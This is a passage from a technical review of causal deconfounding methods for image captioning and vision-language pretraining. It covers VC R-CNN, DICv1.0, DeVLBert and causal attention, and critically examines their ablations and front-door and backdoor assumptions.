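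Photographs may still carry some information about causal direction. Lopez-Paz and colleagues applied NCC to 99,309 MS-COCO images and selected the network features that most looked like effects of an object's presence. For all 20 object classes, these features depended more on the pixels inside the object's bounding box than the features that most looked like causes did. This makes sense because many effects of an object's presence are its own parts, such as a car's wheels. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) calls such asymmetries weak causality signals.

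The results for pairs of whole objects are less convincing. In preliminary tests, Lopez-Paz and colleagues found that the strongest relations included "dining table causes chair" and "television causes sofa". In both cases, a more natural explanation is that someone furnished the room with both objects. They acknowledge that they did not control for confounding or how people selected the images. VC R-CNN does not use even this weak evidence about direction, because during training each region serves as X in some pairs and as Y in others.

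### The captioning results

To find out what the adjustment adds, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of their detector and appended each version's features to the standard ones. The first has only the self predictor. The second also predicts the surrounding objects, but without the causal adjustment, so its features are correlational. The third is the full VC R-CNN. They tested all three with Up-Down, the captioner from *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention*, and with AoANet, a newer captioner from which they removed a self-attention module.

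| Region features | Up-Down CIDEr | AoANet CIDEr | Up-Down CHs (%) | AoANet CHs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard features alone | 122.3 | 126.0 | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| With plain detector features | 125.9 | 128.0 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| With correlational features | 127.5 | 128.6 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| With interventional features | 130.5 | 131.6 | 10.3 | 8.8 |

With VC R-CNN features, Up-Down scores 10.4 CIDEr points above its published 120.1. Of these points, 2.2 come from Wang and colleagues' rerun of the baseline, 3.6 from adding a second detector's features and 1.6 from predicting the context. The remaining 3.0 are the difference between interventional and correlational features. That difference is also 3.0 for AoANet, where removing the self-attention module had lowered the score from 128.4 to 126.0. The result with VC R-CNN is 1.8 points above the complete AoANet's published score of 129.8. Without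 the standard features, VC R-CNN features score only 115.2 with Up-Down and 118.1 with AoANet, because they lack details such as colour.

In a second set of tests, Wang and colleagues replaced the standard features with weaker ones from an ordinary Faster R-CNN and trained each captioner in two ways, on human captions alone and directly for CIDEr. The interventional features beat the correlational ones in all four cases, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The lead is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although the tables give no spread across random seeds.

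The evidence on hallucination is weaker. CHs, the share of captions that mention an absent object, falls steadily for Up-Down. With AoANet, most of the improvement comes from the plain detector features, and the correlational features give a higher CHs than those do. The interventional features reduce CHs from the plain detector's 9.5% to 8.8%, or by about 35 captions in a test set of 5,000. Each percentage has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the random choice of test images, so a difference of 0.7 points is not conclusive.

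### Smaller gains in question answering

Bias can affect a visual question answering model, which answers written questions about pictures, even when its answer is right. When asked whether someone is good at skiing, for instance, the model may focus on the whole person instead of the legs. Wang and colleagues found that 8.4% of the training questions about skiing also mentioned a person, while only 0.2% mentioned a leg.

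On the VQA2.0 dataset, an Up-Down model adapted to answer questions scored 63.2% with standard features, 64.7% with correlational features and 65.4% with interventional features. MCAN, a stronger model, scored 67.1%, 67.4% and 67.7% respectively. The adjustment therefore adds 0.7 points over correlational features for Up-Down and 0.3 for MCAN. On a separate test set, MCAN's overall accuracy rose from 70.63% to 71.21% with interventional features, but its accuracy on questions about numbers fell from 54.04% to 53.28%.

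In a third task, visual commonsense reasoning, a model chooses the right one of four answers to a question about a film scene, and then the right one of four justifications. Features that carry common sense should help with this task. Replacing correlational features with interventional ones raised the share of correct answers from 66.5% to 67.4% for the model R2C, but only from 69.3% to 69.5% for ViLBERT, a stronger model. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains in VQA to models not understanding the questions well enough. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that a stronger model already gets most of what the new features offer from its other inputs.

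### Which part of the method helps

Wang and colleagues also changed the parts of VC R-CNN one at a time. The full method's scores match those for AoANet and MCAN, so the table includes the plain detector and correlational results for those models.

| Version | CIDEr | VQA2.0 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain detector features | 128.0 | 67.2 |
| Correlational features | 128.6 | 67.4 |
| Counted P(z), no attention | 128.9 | 67.2 |
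| Random dictionary with attention | 127.5 | 66.9 |
| Full method | 131.6 | 67.7 |

The version with counted P(z), the closest to the backdoor formula, gains 0.3 CIDEr points over the correlational features and loses 0.2 points of accuracy in question answering. This effect is negligible, as one would expect of a constant vector. Nearly all of the 3.0-point captioning gain appears only with the attention weights, which depart from the formula. The table supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their implementation is effective, but it doesn't support the claim that causal intervention is the reason.

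Attention alone is not enough either, since the version with a random dictionary scores below the plain detector. This is evidence against the idea that any extra parameters would have helped. The random version could in principle learn the same predictions, because the learned matrices around the dictionary can assign any score to each of 80 unrelated vectors. Average object features are probably easier to learn from, since a region's vector already resembles the average for its class. If so, the dictionary gives the context predictor a rough description of Y, and x has to supply the rest. Giving the correlational version Y's vector directly, without any dictionary, would test this, but the paper reports no such control.

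The attention weights do not seem to pick out confounders very well. For a dog and a vase, the supplement by Wang and colleagues shows the largest weight, 0.475, on the row for giraffes, with another 0.325 on microwaves. For a chair and a fork, the top entry is a skateboard. The researchers report these as failures and say they happen especially when X and Y have no obvious relation, although chairs and forks are both found at dining tables. They hope that a better choice of dictionary will fix the problem.

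### Training on a larger dataset

Wang and colleagues also trained VC R-CNN on about 1.07 million images from Open Images, with 500 object classes instead of the 80 in MS-COCO. Results barely changed, although a larger and more varied dataset should help if rare combinations of objects, such as a toilet beside a chair, limit the method. CIDEr was 130.0 for Up-Down and 131.5 for AoANet, compared with 130.5 and 131.6 after training on MS-COCO. MCAN's question-answering accuracy fell from 67.7% to 67.5%. The clearest improvement was in R2C's choice of justifications, where accuracy rose from 69.5% to 69.9%.

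The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger dataset, Open Images, because the captioning and VQA tests use MS-COCO pictures, which favours features trained on MS-COCO. The plain detector and correlational features did not benefit from Open Images either. The training schedule may also have been too short. At the stated 220,000 steps of eight pictures each, training would have covered each Open Images picture fewer than two times. The features still transferred with almost no loss, which is a point in their favour.

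In the notes published with their code, Wang and colleagues suggest that MS-COCO may already contain enough common sense for tasks built on it, and advise users to train VC R-CNN on the same dataset as their final task. This advice is sound in practice but hard to reconcile with the original aim of learning relations that do not depend on one dataset's patterns. They also write that the quality of the features cannot be measured during training, so users have to try them in other tasks. A more direct check could have used the object counts to compare the context predictor's output for each pair of classes with both P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) and see which it matches, but the paper does not report this comparison.

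## Deconfounded Image Captioning: a front-door mediator drawn from ConceptNet (2020)

VC R-CNN changes the features that a captioner receives. In the same year, Yang and colleagues changed the decoder, which turns those features into words. Their system, DICv1.0, uses front-door adjustment with common-sense facts as the mediator, and adds backdoor adjustment for a confounder that the facts introduce. They also built a backdoor-only version of the same captioner and compared the two formulas directly.

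### The pretraining dataset as confounder

Yang and colleagues choose the front-door formula because they consider the pretraining dataset to be the confounder. Backdoor adjustment would require estimating P(caption | image, d) separately for every part d of that dataset, which they argue is impossible once pretraining is over and the data are no longer available.

The data were available in the paper's own experiments, since the detector learned from Visual Genome, a public collection of annotated photographs. But having the files does not solve the harder problem of how to divide such a collection into values of a confounder.

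Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) drew the opposite conclusion from a very similar graph in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, which shares an author with the captioning paper. They study classifiers that learn new classes from a handful of pictures, and they too treat pretrained knowledge as the confounder. But they use backdoor adjustment, even when the pretraining data are unavailable, by looking for strata inside the network. One version divides the feature vector into equal blocks and treats each block as a value of the confounder. Another uses the pretraining classes, representing each class by its average feature multiplied by the probability that the image belongs to it.

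These strata are only proxies for parts of a dataset, and both depend on the image, so they have the same weaknesses as the confounder dictionaries described above. Still, they show that whether a confounder counts as "unobserved" depends partly on how rough a proxy one will accept.

Later papers have reused the argument for the front-door formula outside image captioning. *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting* (2022) applies it to large language models, whose pretraining data outsiders usually cannot see. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) rules out backdoor adjustment for pretrained networks because their datasets are often too large to access and divide.

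### Common-sense facts as the mediator

Yang and colleagues took their mediator from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge stored as (subject, relation, object) triples, such as "Apple Is Red". They searched it with the nouns, verbs and adjectives that appear more than 20 times in the MS-COCO captions. They then dropped triples with a ConceptNet weight below 2.5 or a word outside the captioner's vocabulary, leaving 9,590.

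The search creates a second confounder. A key word such as "apple" determines which triples enter the collection and also appears in captions, so it influences both the mediator and the outcome. Unlike the pretraining dataset, the key words are known, so backdoor adjustment can control for them.

Let X be the image, M the triple, Y the caption and S the key word. The derivation follows the usual two front-door steps. In the graph that Yang and colleagues draw, the step from image to triple needs no adjustment, because every backdoor path between the two runs through the caption, which is a collider. The step from triple to caption has an extra backdoor path through the key word, M ← S → Y, so the inner average runs over key words as well as images. This gives the formula behind DICv1.0:

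P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_s P(s) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | m, s, x′).

Without S, this is the ordinary front-door formula. Multiplying P(s) by P(x′) is valid only if key words and images are independent, as they are in the graph. But the key words come from captions that people wrote about these images, so independence is doubtful.

### How the decoder estimates the averages

NWGM moves all three averages inside the softmax, so the decoder needs an average triple, an average key word and an average visual feature. The same type of module computes each average. It holds a dictionary with a 1,000-dimensional vector for each entry and averages these vectors, weighting them by softmax attention from a context vector h that summarises the decoder's state.

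The dictionaries contain 9,590 triples, 1,342 key words and 10,000 typical visual features. Their entries are trainable, with about 21 million parameters in all, so training can move an entry away from the triple or feature it started as. Yang and colleagues slow this by giving the dictionary modules a tenth of the usual learning rate.

The formula weights by P(s) and P(x′), but the modules compute P(s | h) and P(x′ | h). Yang and colleagues concede that P(s) is correct for the key words, since nothing in their graph leads from h to S. They condition on h anyway, because the average would otherwise be constant.

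"Deconfounded Image Captioning" does give a causal reason for the visual features. When the decoder picks its next word, the words so far influence which part of the image it attends to. The paper's word-level graph therefore has an arrow from h to X, and once h is fixed, P(x′ | h) is the right weight.

But h depends on the image as well as the words so far, because the decoder computes it from the previous word, its own previous output and the mean of all the region features in the image. A weight that depends on h therefore also depends on the image being captioned, whereas the front-door formula removes confounding by averaging over other images.

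The earlier front-door example shows how much this matters. There, the observed probability was 0.77 and the adjusted one 0.67, with equal weights on x′ = 1 and x′ = 0. If the weights lean towards the actual case, say 0.9 on x′ = 1, the result is

0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6) + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Four fifths of the correction is lost. Comparing the weights in DICv1.0 across different images would help to show how far they favour the actual image.

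### Checking the front-door conditions

The formula is valid only if the mediator carries the whole effect of the image on the caption, a condition that *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) calls complete mediation. DICv1.0 does not meet this condition. Its last layer receives the average triple, the average key word, the average visual feature and a vector of image features that the decoder selects by attention, so the image can affect the caption without passing through any triple.

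Yang and colleagues justify the extra input by arguing that the attended vector is also a sample of the visual features, so it belongs in the sum over x′. But the decoder gives the image being captioned a separate input, while the sum should weight it by no more than its share of all images.

In a linear model, as *An expanded version of the front door criterion* (2024) explains, the front-door estimate is the product of two coefficients, β for the effect of X on M and δ for the effect of M on Y. If X also has a direct effect γ on Y, the true total effect is βδ + γ, but the formula still gives βδ. Front-door adjustment treats any association that remains between X and Y at a fixed M as confounding, so it removes real direct effects along with the bias.

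In captioning, most of what matters would be in γ. Facts like "Apple Is Red" do not include how many things a picture contains or where they are, so a photograph of one dog and a photograph of two could retrieve the same facts in the same proportions. P(m | x) would then be equal for both, and an exact front-door calculation would give "two dogs" the same probability in each case. The direct connection probably makes DICv1.0 a usable captioner, but it also means that the network does not compute the effect in the formula.

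The step from image to triple requires that no open backdoor path connect them. If the relevant key word changes with what the picture shows, the scene influences both the image and the key word, and the path from image to scene to key word to triple is open. Holding the key word fixed in this step as well would close the path, but the formula uses P(m | x), not P(m | x, s). If the key words are instead one fixed list for all pictures, the path disappears, but a fixed list cannot make triples and captions vary together, so there is no confounding by key words to remove.

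The remaining condition is that the image should block every backdoor path from the triple to the caption. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* acknowledges that it does not, and adds the adjustment for S to repair this. Adjusting for an observed confounder is sound in principle. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) also gives an example where a front-door formula is correct for a set of variables that fails the criterion, so a violation does not necessarily make the answer wrong. But someone would have to derive the result for the particular graph, and no such derivation covers the direct connection in DICv1.0.

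Finally, the formula requires each triple to occur sometimes with each kind of image. The softmax gives all 9,590 triples a weight above zero, but this does not meet the requirement. For a given image and context, the decoder always receives one blended vector of triples, so training provides no examples of how a caption would change if the same image came with a different fact.

### The two adjustments compared

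Yang and colleagues compared five versions of the Up-Down captioner, training them on 113,287 MS-COCO images and testing them on 5,000. The backdoor version attends to the word embeddings of the 80 object classes. The triples-only version uses the ConceptNet facts but doesn't average over other images, so it serves as the control for the mediator. The front-door version adds that average, and DICv1.0 adds the key words.

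| Version | CIDEr | CHs (%) | CHi (%) | Gender | Attribute | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 125.3 | 13.7 | 8.9 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Backdoor | 126.9 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Triples only | 126.5 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Front-door | 127.6 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Both (DICv1.0) | 128.2 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The last three columns give accuracy for particular kinds of words. If a caption mentions a skateboard, for example, the gender test checks whether its word for the person agrees with the human captions. Yang and colleagues compute the accuracy for each word separately before averaging, so a captioner cannot score well by always writing "man".

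DICv1.0 gains 2.9 CIDEr points over the baseline. The triples contribute 1.2 points, the average over visual features 1.1 and the key words 0.6. The effect on hallucination is larger, with about 175 fewer of the 5,000 test captions mentioning an absent object. The average over visual features accounts for more than half of that reduction. The key words account for only about 15 captions, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

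With the triples alone, the accuracy for attributes rose from 0.41 to 0.46, so on average they seem to help more than they mislead. Some triples could still make a bias worse. "Apple Is Red" describes typical apples, and a captioner that relies on it could call a green apple red.

The best evidence for causal intervention comes from comparing the triples-only version with the front-door version. CHs falls by 1.8 points, gender accuracy rises by 0.06 and attribute accuracy by 0.09, while CIDEr rises by only 1.1. A method that removes bias should produce roughly this pattern. But the front-door version also adds a dictionary of 10 million trainable numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the intervention. A fairer control would use a dictionary of the same size filled with random vectors, as Wang and colleagues did for VC R-CNN. Their random dictionary made the captioner perform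 worse, which suggests that size alone may not explain the gain here, but the visual entries could still help as ordinary extra features.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the table that front-door adjustment is the better choice when the confounder is unobserved. The front-door version beats the backdoor version on every measure, with a 0.7-point advantage on both CIDEr and CHs. However, it uses 19,590 dictionary entries from two sources, one of them an outside database, while the backdoor version uses 80. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the added information.

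The backdoor version does very well for its size, beating the version with 9,590 triples on all six measures. It has an advantage on hallucination in particular, because the added module helps the decoder choose among its 80 entries, which are the same object classes that CHAIR checks.

In a separate test, 20 people ranked 50 captions from the baseline, the backdoor version and DICv1.0 by how well they matched the images, with ties allowed. They judged DICv1.0's captions more consistent with the images. This supports the automatic scores, but the test left out the front-door version, so it can't be used to determine which formula works better.

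### Gains on stronger captioners

Only part of the improvement over published systems comes from the method. Up-Down's published CIDEr was 120.1, and Up-Down with DICv1.0 reached 128.2. Retraining the baseline accounts for 5.2 points of that 8.1-point difference, and the method accounts for the remaining 2.9, which is the gain reported in the ablation.

The gain is smaller with AoANet. The 2020 results table lists DICv1.0 at 130.7 and the published AoANet at 129.8, though the paper's abstract gives 131.1 for the best single model. On the official MS-COCO server, which scores captions for images whose human captions are hidden, CIDEr with 40 reference captions per image rose from 126.2 to 128.4. When Yang and colleagues trained on human captions alone, without rewarding the captioner for its CIDEr score, the AoANet version reached 120.1, 0.3 points ahead of the next best system in their table.

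DICv1.0 works only in the decoder and leaves the visual features unchanged. Liu and colleagues later criticised this because they trace part of the bias to the detector. DICv1.0 and VC R-CNN features were both tested on Up-Down and AoANet, so combining them would have been a natural experiment, but the ablation covers only the standard features.

### Whether unlimited data would remove the confounder

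If the pretraining dataset is the confounder, a better dataset should reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues argue that unlimited pretraining data would remove the confounder altogether. They therefore reinterpret large-scale pretraining as one of several existing ways to reduce confounding, and present their own method as one that needs fewer resources. In their comparison, DICv1.0 was competitive with VLP, a 2019 captioner pretrained on about 3 million images with text, some 30 times the number in MS-COCO.

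Taken literally, the claim is mistaken, because more data reduce only random error, and confounding is a systematic error that remains in a sample of any size. If cake appears with forks in 80% of pictures, a billion more pictures from the same source will only give a more precise estimate of that 80%. The claim is more reasonable if unlimited data means data that cover every combination of objects, including the rare ones. A network could then learn from many examples what a fork looks like without cake, and its features would be less likely to mix the two.

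Yue and colleagues make the related argument that P(Y | X) approaches P(Y | do(X)) as the number of training examples per class in the final task grows. They reason that a network can guess which picture a feature came from only when there are few examples. In one comparison, a five-class classifier scored 79% with 5 examples per class and 95% with 550. More examples would also improve a classifier for ordinary statistical reasons, so the improvement does not establish the causal explanation. If the argument were right, a captioner trained on more than 100,000 images would need little adjustment for confounding, at least with common objects. Yue and colleagues partly avoid this conclusion by counting any task as few-shot if its data are small relative to the pretraining data.

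Much larger models now allow a rougher test. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) examined 194 models that match images to text, trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. One of their benchmarks, UrbanCars, shows cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds next to a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The score is the accuracy on the combination the model handles worst, for example a country car in a city with a traffic light.

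Models trained on larger datasets tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars and 0.57 on a benchmark with a single bias. The number of parameters barely correlated with the UrbanCars score (0.05). Models trained on a curated set of about 2 billion samples averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation alone, although the averages cover different models and the curated set had other improvements. These results support the weaker version of the claim, that more and better-chosen data reduce reliance on coincidences. They don't show that size alone removes it, since models trained on an unfiltered set thousands of times larger than MS-COCO still got nearly half of their worst group wrong.

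## DeVLBert: backdoor adjustment in pre-training, tested out of domain (2020)

Yang and colleagues attributed the confounding to pretraining but corrected the captioner rather than the pretrained network. In *DeVLBert* (2020), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues moved the correction into pretraining. They started from ViLBERT, which Lu, Batra and colleagues introduced in 2019. ViLBERT extends BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, to images with captions. One stream of layers processes the words, another processes region features, and attention layers pass information between them.

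Training hides about 15% of the words and image regions. The network predicts each hidden word, or the object class of each hidden region, from what remains. It also learns to predict whether a caption belongs to an image. Researchers can then fine-tune the network for other tasks.

A model trained to fill in gaps learns to use any cue that helps, including words and objects that merely tend to appear together. Zhang and colleagues counted such pairs in Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3.3 million web images with text from the pages they came from. The probability of a shirt in the image given the word "instrument" in the caption is 5.98%, and backdoor adjustment lowers it to 3.10%. The researchers suggest that the shirt and the instrument appear together because of a common cause, a person. If that is the whole explanation and the adjustment is complete, 3.10% should equal the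 share of all images that contain a shirt.

Zhang and colleagues say they are aiming for features that still work when the data change, rather than strict causal inference. Ordinary tests can provide evidence for or against whether the features do this.

### Four designs

VC R-CNN predicted one region from another. In a BERT-style network this is harder to arrange, because attention has already mixed information from every word and region into each final vector. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of choosing x and y. Three of them use the formula

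softmax(W[x, Σ_z P(z) α_y(z) z]),

where the square brackets join two vectors and P(z) comes from counts in the data. The weight α_y(z) is the similarity between y and the dictionary row z, divided by the sum of the similarities for all rows. It depends on the outcome, as in VC R-CNN, but Zhang and colleagues set it to zero for the row that matches the token being predicted ("token" here means a word or a region). The row for cats therefore can't help to predict a cat.

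| Design | x | y | Runs per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hidden token | same token, from a second run with nothing hidden | 2 |
| B | each visible token | hidden token | 1 |
| C | each visible token | hidden token, from a second run with nothing hidden | 2 |
| D | no separate x | visible token, standing for x and y together | 1 |

Designs A and B replace the ordinary prediction of hidden regions and nouns, while C and D add a new task alongside it. Design B is closest to the backdoor formula. Its y is usually a vector the network builds from context alone, so the weights contain little information about the answer beyond what the context contains. In A and C, y comes from a run in which the network's input included the answer.

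Design D became DeVLBert. Its formula is

softmax(W Σ_z P(z) α_r(z) z),

where r is the final vector of a visible token. The separate x is gone, and so is the rule that excludes the matching row. The network predicts a token from a vector that already contains it, by finding similar rows in the dictionary. Everything the predictor knows about the token reaches it through the weights α_r(z). With the weights P(z) alone, it would make the same prediction for every token.

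This is hard to describe as backdoor adjustment, which needs an estimate of P(Y | X, z) with X and Y kept separate. Zhang and colleagues reply that a z correlated with both X and Y is likely to be a confounder. But mediators and colliders also correlate with both, and a confounder dictionary should leave them out.

### Which words and objects count as confounders

The visual dictionary holds average object features, as in VC R-CNN, but for 1,600 detector classes instead of 80. The language dictionary has 156 rows, while BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. Each row is the average BERT vector of one common noun across many sentences. Zhang and colleagues chose nouns because nouns carry meaning and correspond to objects. They dropped rare nouns, which they considered less likely to be confounders.

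Among words, only nouns can serve as x or y. The adjustment therefore does not cover a link between a chair and the verb "sit", or between an apple and the adjective "red".

DeVLBert adds the adjustment in stages. The first version covers only regions, and the second also covers words, with separate dictionaries for regions and words. The third is cross-modal, so regions can also draw on the noun dictionary and words on the visual one.

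### Results against ViLBERT

Zhang and colleagues pretrained on 3.04 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, slightly fewer than the 3.1 million used for ViLBERT because more links had expired. They otherwise followed ViLBERT's procedure. In image retrieval, the network receives a caption and ranks 1,000 test photographs from Flickr30k. It does this both after fine-tuning on other Flickr30k photographs and without fine-tuning (zero-shot retrieval). The table gives recall at 1 and 5 in percent.

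| Version | Fine-tuned R@1 | Fine-tuned R@5 | Zero-shot R@1 | Zero-shot R@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 58.2 | 84.9 | 31.9 | 61.1 |
| A, regions | 60.3 | 86.2 | 30.2 | 59.5 |
| A, regions and words | 58.3 | 85.5 | 25.4 | 54.7 |
| B, regions | 58.9 | 85.3 | 33.0 | 62.2 |
| C, regions | not reported | not reported | 27.0 | 56.2 |
| D, regions | 59.3 | 85.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |
| D, regions and words | 60.3 | 86.7 | 34.9 | 65.5 |
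| D, cross-modal (DeVLBert) | 61.6 | 87.1 | 36.0 | 67.1 |

DeVLBert ranks the correct image first for about 170 more of the 5,000 test captions after fine-tuning, and for about 205 more without fine-tuning. On VQA 2.0 visual question answering, accuracy rises only from 70.6% to 71.1% on one test set and from 70.9% to 71.5% on another.

Three of the seven adjusted versions do worse than ViLBERT at zero-shot retrieval. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designs with two runs need longer training. They attribute the especially poor result for Design A with words to the network predicting only nouns in training, so that it learns other words badly. These explanations are plausible, but they imply that the details of training matter at least as much as the presence of an adjustment. Design B, the most faithful to the formula, gains 0.7 points after fine-tuning and 1.1 without it. Design D, which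 has no separate x, gains the most.

### Whether the adjustment causes the gains

The ablation lacks a control without the intervention. Each step from ViLBERT to DeVLBert adds a dictionary, new parameters and a new prediction task at once. Ordinary ViLBERT learns to predict only the hidden 15% of tokens, while Design D also predicts visible ones, so the network gets more feedback from each picture. The cross-modal version connects visual classes with nouns, and this connection should help a network match pictures to captions whether or not it removes confounding. A plain classifier on the same visible tokens, or a dictionary of random vectors, would have tested these explanations.

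The ViLBERT baseline is also uncertain. Its scores match the published ones, so Zhang and colleagues apparently did not retrain it alongside their own model. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) reports a recall at 1 of 59.8% on the fine-tuned retrieval task for a ViLBERT retrained on 2.77 million pairs with somewhat different settings. That is 1.6 points above the published figure, nearly half of DeVLBert's 3.4-point gain.

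Random variation could also explain some of DeVLBert's gains. In *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022), Chen, Garcia and colleagues trained a ViLBERT-based model ten times with different random seeds. Recall at 5 on Flickr30k ranged from 84.80% to 87.24%, which includes both ViLBERT's 84.9% and DeVLBert's 87.1%. VQA accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, about the size of DeVLBert's gain. However, *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* found ViLBERT less sensitive than some similar models to the pretraining seed, at least for retrieval and VQA. Neither study measured the spread for zero-shot retrieval, where DeVLBert's gains are largest, and Zhang and colleagues report only one score per version.

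Changes to ViLBERT with no causal motivation have produced similar improvements. In *12-in-1* (2019), Lu, Goswami and colleagues fixed two faults in its pretraining. The network could often guess a hidden region from other boxes that overlapped it, so they hid those boxes as well. They also stopped training it to predict hidden content when the caption belonged to a different image. With the same collection of captions and a stronger object detector, their model reached a recall at 1 of 61.1% on Flickr30k and 71.8% accuracy on VQA, compared with DeVLBert's 61.6% and 71.1%. The detector may account for some of the improvement.

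Changing the matching task improved zero-shot retrieval even more. In *InterBERT*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) made some of the wrong captions in pretraining resemble the right ones, so their model had to learn finer distinctions. This raised zero-shot recall at 1 from 43.3% to 49.2%, a gain of 5.9 points compared with DeVLBert's 4.1.

Zhang and colleagues also compared DeVLBert with VC R-CNN, using both as fixed feature extractors. DeVLBert scored much higher on retrieval, with a recall at 1 of 39.2% against 15.0%, but only slightly higher on VQA, at 53.5% against 53.2%. The retrieval result is weak evidence about the effect of deconfounding, because DeVLBert was trained on millions of matched images and captions, while VC R-CNN was trained only on images and the BERT model that supplied its text features only on text. Comparing DeVLBert with ViLBERT, also used as a fixed feature extractor,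 would have been more informative.

### What "out of domain" means

In this literature, pretraining is in-domain if it uses datasets that also appear in the later tasks, and out-of-domain if it does not. Conceptual Captions counts as out-of-domain for Flickr30k and for VQA, whose pictures come from MS-COCO. The web captions in Conceptual Captions are often vague or refer to things outside the picture, whereas people wrote the Flickr30k captions to describe what they saw. Some Conceptual Captions images do appear in common test sets, however, and *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* removed them.

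Changing the dataset is only a weak test of deconfounding. Shirts may appear with instruments about as often on Flickr as on the rest of the web. If so, a network that relies on this pattern would score no worse on Flickr. A stronger test would change a known association, for example by using pictures of instruments without people, and report the scores for those pictures separately.

Fine-tuning further weakens the out-of-domain test. Before testing, the network trains on about 29,000 Flickr30k photographs for ordinary retrieval and on questions about MS-COCO pictures for VQA. It can therefore learn associations that also hold in the test data, and using them will usually raise its score. Zero-shot retrieval skips fine-tuning, so its 4.1-point gain is the best evidence for DeVLBert. Even there, the region features come from a detector trained on Visual Genome, which researchers usually class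 as in-domain.

DeVLBert scored 36.0% on zero-shot retrieval, against 49.2% for InterBERT. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to InterBERT having pretrained on MS-COCO, which they say was the test dataset. But Lin and colleagues tested InterBERT on Flickr30k, which it had not trained on, and the ViLBERT procedure that DeVLBert follows also uses Flickr30k. Pretraining on MS-COCO may still have helped InterBERT, because people wrote the captions in both datasets.

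The paper's examples show learned associations more directly. When asked what some sandwiches are sitting on, DeVLBert answers "cutting board", while ViLBERT gives the more common answer, "table". In a shorter version of the paper, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report that adjustment lowers the probability of sky given clouds from 5.79% to 4.8%, which they treat as removing a spurious correlation. But clouds are in the sky, so weakening this link loses useful knowledge.

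### The 2022 follow-up: using both probabilities

*Debiasing Event Understanding for Visual Commonsense Tasks* (Seo, Jung and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in models that describe what is happening in a picture and infer people's intentions. In one example, a person kneels beside a bed where someone else is lying. A standard model wrote "sit up from the couch", apparently because there was a chair in the room. After the researchers removed the chair from the input, it wrote "lying in the bed".

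Seo and colleagues wanted a score for how strongly each object causes an event, so that they could decide which object to remove. For the event of sitting, DeVLBert's estimate of P(Y | do(X)) was correctly high for a dining table, but for a bench, which is rare in the data, it was about as low as for a refrigerator. They therefore combined this estimate with P(Y | X) from ViLBERT, in a score that rises with P(Y | do(X)) and falls with P(Y | X).

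Suppose, for illustration, that P(sit | do(X)) is 0.02 for both the bench and the refrigerator, while P(sit | X) is 0.01 for the bench and 0.06 for the refrigerator. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 2 for the bench and 0.33 for the refrigerator. The refrigerator's low ratio suggests that its link with sitting is spurious, because the observed probability is much higher than the adjusted one. Seo and colleagues searched over simple sums, differences, products and ratios of this kind, and kept the one that best identified object-event pairs people had marked as spurious.

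The bench example is more likely a failure of estimation than a limitation of do-calculus, the set of rules for working with interventions, as they present it. P(sit | do(bench)) is the probability of sitting once a bench is there, so it should be high however rare benches are. It is also doubtful that their estimate is an interventional probability. They fine-tuned DeVLBert to pick the right event description for each image, then rescaled its scores into probabilities. They did the same with ViLBERT and called the result P(Y | X). Both networks therefore trained on the same observed pairs and differed only in their pretraining.

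The combined score cut the error rate in recognising rare but causal pairs from 19% to 15%. To apply it to a new picture, the researchers used ViLBERT to predict the event, found the object with the lowest causal score for that event and deleted all regions of that object's class. They rated the resulting event descriptions with METEOR, which measures overlap with human descriptions. For rare pairs, METEOR rose from 12.29 with DeVLBert's score alone to 12.97 with the combined score. For frequent pairs it barely changed, from 14.16 to 14.15, as expected if combining the scores mainly corrects poor estimates for rare objects.

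On the justification part of visual commonsense reasoning, accuracy was 62.94% with all objects present. Deleting objects by DeVLBert's score raised it to 63.90%, and deleting them by the combined score, which also used human labels, raised it to 64.22%. DeVLBert's score alone therefore achieved most of the gain. Seo and colleagues did not test deletion by ViLBERT's score alone or deletion of random objects, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain depends on DeVLBert's adjustment.

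## Causal attention: front-door adjustment inside the attention layer (2021)

DeVLBert adds its adjustment through a prediction task during pretraining, while *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) changes the attention layer itself. The new layer, called causal attention (CATT), can go into almost any captioner or question-answering network. It uses the front-door formula, which three of the four authors had also used in *Deconfounded Image Captioning*. Its mediator is whatever the attention layer selects from the input, rather than a fact from ConceptNet as in the earlier paper.

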